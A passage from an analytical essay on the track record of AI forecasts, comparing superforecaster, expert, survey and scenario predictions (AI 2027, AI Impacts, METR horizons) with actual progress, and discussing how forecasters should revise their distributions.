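Forecasts of spending on AI were also too low. Hadshar compared the tournament's answers with Epoch's estimates. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Epoch put the figure for 2023 at $60 million. One participant had written that "The days of 'easy money' may be over," pointing to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. The superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles implied that spending would grow 6.4% to 11% a year until 2050, while Epoch's extrapolation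 gave 34% to 91%.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, and adjusting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made the climate ones worse.

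Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, though there is no evidence that it beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have done badly on the four AI results.

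### The expert panel's first results

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 question can't resolve below that.

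The miss was less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. At the time of the survey, each of the four leading models had solved one problem. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five of 15 about one time in six. Only the best result by any model counted, so unlucky scores didn't offset lucky ones. Forecasters should have allowed for this effect, but a lucky score is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving.

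The panel also allowed too little for fast progress in METR's time horizons. In the spring 2026 survey described earlier, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the public's was 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median with more than seven months left in the year. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, reaching the experts' median would take another 17 days.

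Small changes in METR's method can matter more than that remaining gap. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, about six weeks of progress at the same rate. In November Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements again. A forecaster therefore needs to know which version will be used to resolve the question. Without the panellists' full ranges, we can't conclude from a low median that their intervals were too narrow.

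### Forecasts that expected too much too soon

By contrast, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Four months after its publication, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted on LessWrong that OpenAI's new GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's superexponential curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and called the gap strong evidence against the model. Another commenter pointed to SWE-bench, where the scenario had the best score rising from about 64% to 85% by the end of August. The actual score reached about 75%, a gain of 11 points instead of 21, or roughly half the predicted pace. By the end of the year it was 80.9%, still below the scenario's figure for August.

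The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. Its later estimate was somewhat higher. If progress stayed at 65%, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen in May 2028, 37 months after publication.

The commenter who dismissed the curve in August 2025 did so too quickly, though. By May 2026 the best 80% horizon had risen from 25 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes, doubling about every three months, although METR changed its tasks in between. It was still short of the four hours the curve had given for December. The gap is larger in Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI, described earlier.

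Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is evidence against the scenario's dates but not against the forecasters' distributions. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AGI runs from 2027 to after 2050, so a delay of about a year falls well within it.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" also moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028. Most of this 16-month shift could have happened without any bad news. If the chance of arrival were the same every month and the median wait were 20 months, the median would still be 20 months away after 11 months without success, so the median date would have moved 11 months later.

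Earlier changes were much larger. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reports that the forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, rose, and fell again around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its PaLM language model. The PaLM paper mostly confirmed a trend researchers already knew. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which surprised the public far more, barely moved the median. Kokotajlo, who was one of the forecasters, suggested that news sometimes moves forecasts just because it prompts people to think about the question again.

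The question also requires a single system to pass several tests, including a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person. Someone has to organize that test, so a later median may partly reflect doubt that anyone will do so soon.

### Two verdicts on the 2016 survey

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. Alexander graded the answers in June 2023. He counted six milestones that AI had reached earlier than the median forecast and six that were late, and judged the forecasts remarkably accurate. Only one milestone fell outside its forecast range. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

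The verdict on these forecasts depends heavily on how the milestones are judged. In the essay's first table, AI reached three milestones between six months and a year after the median date, and five more were overdue, so a strict count gives eight late milestones rather than six. The same table counts the transcription of accented speech and the reconstruction of a 3D scene from video as achieved, but a later table doesn't. Without those two, only four milestones came early. The forecasts can therefore look unbiased, with six milestones early and six late, or too optimistic, with four early and eight late.

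Whether AI reaches a milestone earlier or later than forecast can also depend on how the question was worded. Researchers said 2020 when asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes. They said 50% when asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026. AI did it in 2021, which was late by the first answer and early by the second.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the researchers' median dates. This makes the forecasts look worse than they may be, because the earliest median was 2024, so none of the milestones could yet have been late.

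The 2022 answers still put some milestones too late. AI had already reached three of the nine milestones before the survey, including playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which researchers expected in 2027. It reached six of the other 29 within a year, at least five of them before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance. If the forecasts were calibrated, only about three of the 29 should ever come that early. But ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the six, so this is closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

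Alexander suggests that researchers answer partly by choosing a length of time that sounds reasonable. The median date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Someone who always says "about six years" will look very accurate if the event happens six years after the first survey and foolish if it happens shortly after the second.

Neither count includes the largest miss, because that forecast was still open in 2023. In 2016 the median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. If the apparent solution of a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 holds up, AI has reached that milestone 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

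### Why fast surprises come first

Milestones that AI reaches sooner than forecast are scored before those it reaches later than forecast, which is the early-resolution problem described earlier. The Olympiad question asked in what year AI would succeed, so it was among the tournament's resolved questions in 2025 only because AI had succeeded. Without that question, the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI results rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%. Both groups still underestimated progress, but by less.

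The panel's questions about the best score and the longest horizon in 2026 have the same asymmetry. A record can exceed the forecast in May, but nobody can know that it has fallen short until the end of December. Similarly, the earlier forecast for problems that AI solves without written reasoning had a 2030 median of 30 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, and GPT-6 Astra may already have reached it. If progress had been slow, the forecast would still be open and few people would be discussing it.

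The choice of questions adds to the effect. People like to forecast benchmark scores that AI companies are competing to raise. Questions about less visible tasks, such as running a project with several colleagues, are rare because they are hard to grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

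Economic measures other than AI revenue have moved less than benchmark scores. AI revenue, at $30.4 billion a year, is still only about a thousandth of American output, so its fast growth doesn't yet test the economists' view that AI will have modest effects on the whole economy. Someone who forecast a large rise in AI revenue and ordinary economic growth for 2025 would have done well on both.

### Widening a distribution or shifting it

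If outcomes fall outside a forecaster's intervals too often on both sides, the forecaster should widen them. If the misses are mostly on one side, the forecaster should shift the whole distribution. The two corrections can have the same effect on the chance of fast progress but opposite effects on the chance of slow progress. The next table applies each correction to the lognormal forecast used earlier.

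| Forecast | Chance within four years | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (log-standard deviation 1.2) | 18% | 12 years | 56 years |
| Wider (log-standard deviation 1.5) | 23% | 12 years | 82 years |
| Shifted (every date 20% sooner) | 23% | 9.6 years | 45 years |

The tournament gives superforecasters a reason to shift their benchmark forecasts towards faster progress. Widening the forecasts would put more probability on very low benchmark scores as well as high ones, and the forecasters had not failed to anticipate very low scores. The intervals in the 2025 survey were about the right width, so there is little reason to widen them and only a weak case for a small shift.

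A forecaster who revises their benchmark forecasts should move their AGI date according to how much of the wait they think depends on the abilities that benchmarks measure. Suppose their median is 12 years, and they think half the wait depends on those abilities and half on abilities that benchmarks leave out. If the first half turns out to go 50% faster than expected, the wait falls to 6 ÷ 1.5 + 6, or 10 years. It should fall to about eight years if they think benchmarks measure nearly everything that matters, and stay at 12 if they think benchmarks measure almost none of it.

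Whether forecasters should now expect faster or slower progress also depends on their original forecast. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold should expect faster progress than they did before. Someone who adopted the dates in *AI 2027* in April 2025 should have moved them later after the first year. News that AI is improving "faster than experts predicted" is no reason to bring a date forward if that date already assumed even faster progress.

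A group's track record can also change how much weight its forecast deserves. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. If the four AI results count as one surprise, the experts' forecast should get about 2.8 times the weight of the superforecasters', which raises the combined forecast to 6.9%. If they count as four independent surprises, the ratio is about 65 and the combined forecast rises to 8.9%.

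Even that small increase is justified only if people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast AGI well. The tournament provides no direct evidence that they do. Across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on risks over the rest of the century. The tournament's next large group of questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030.
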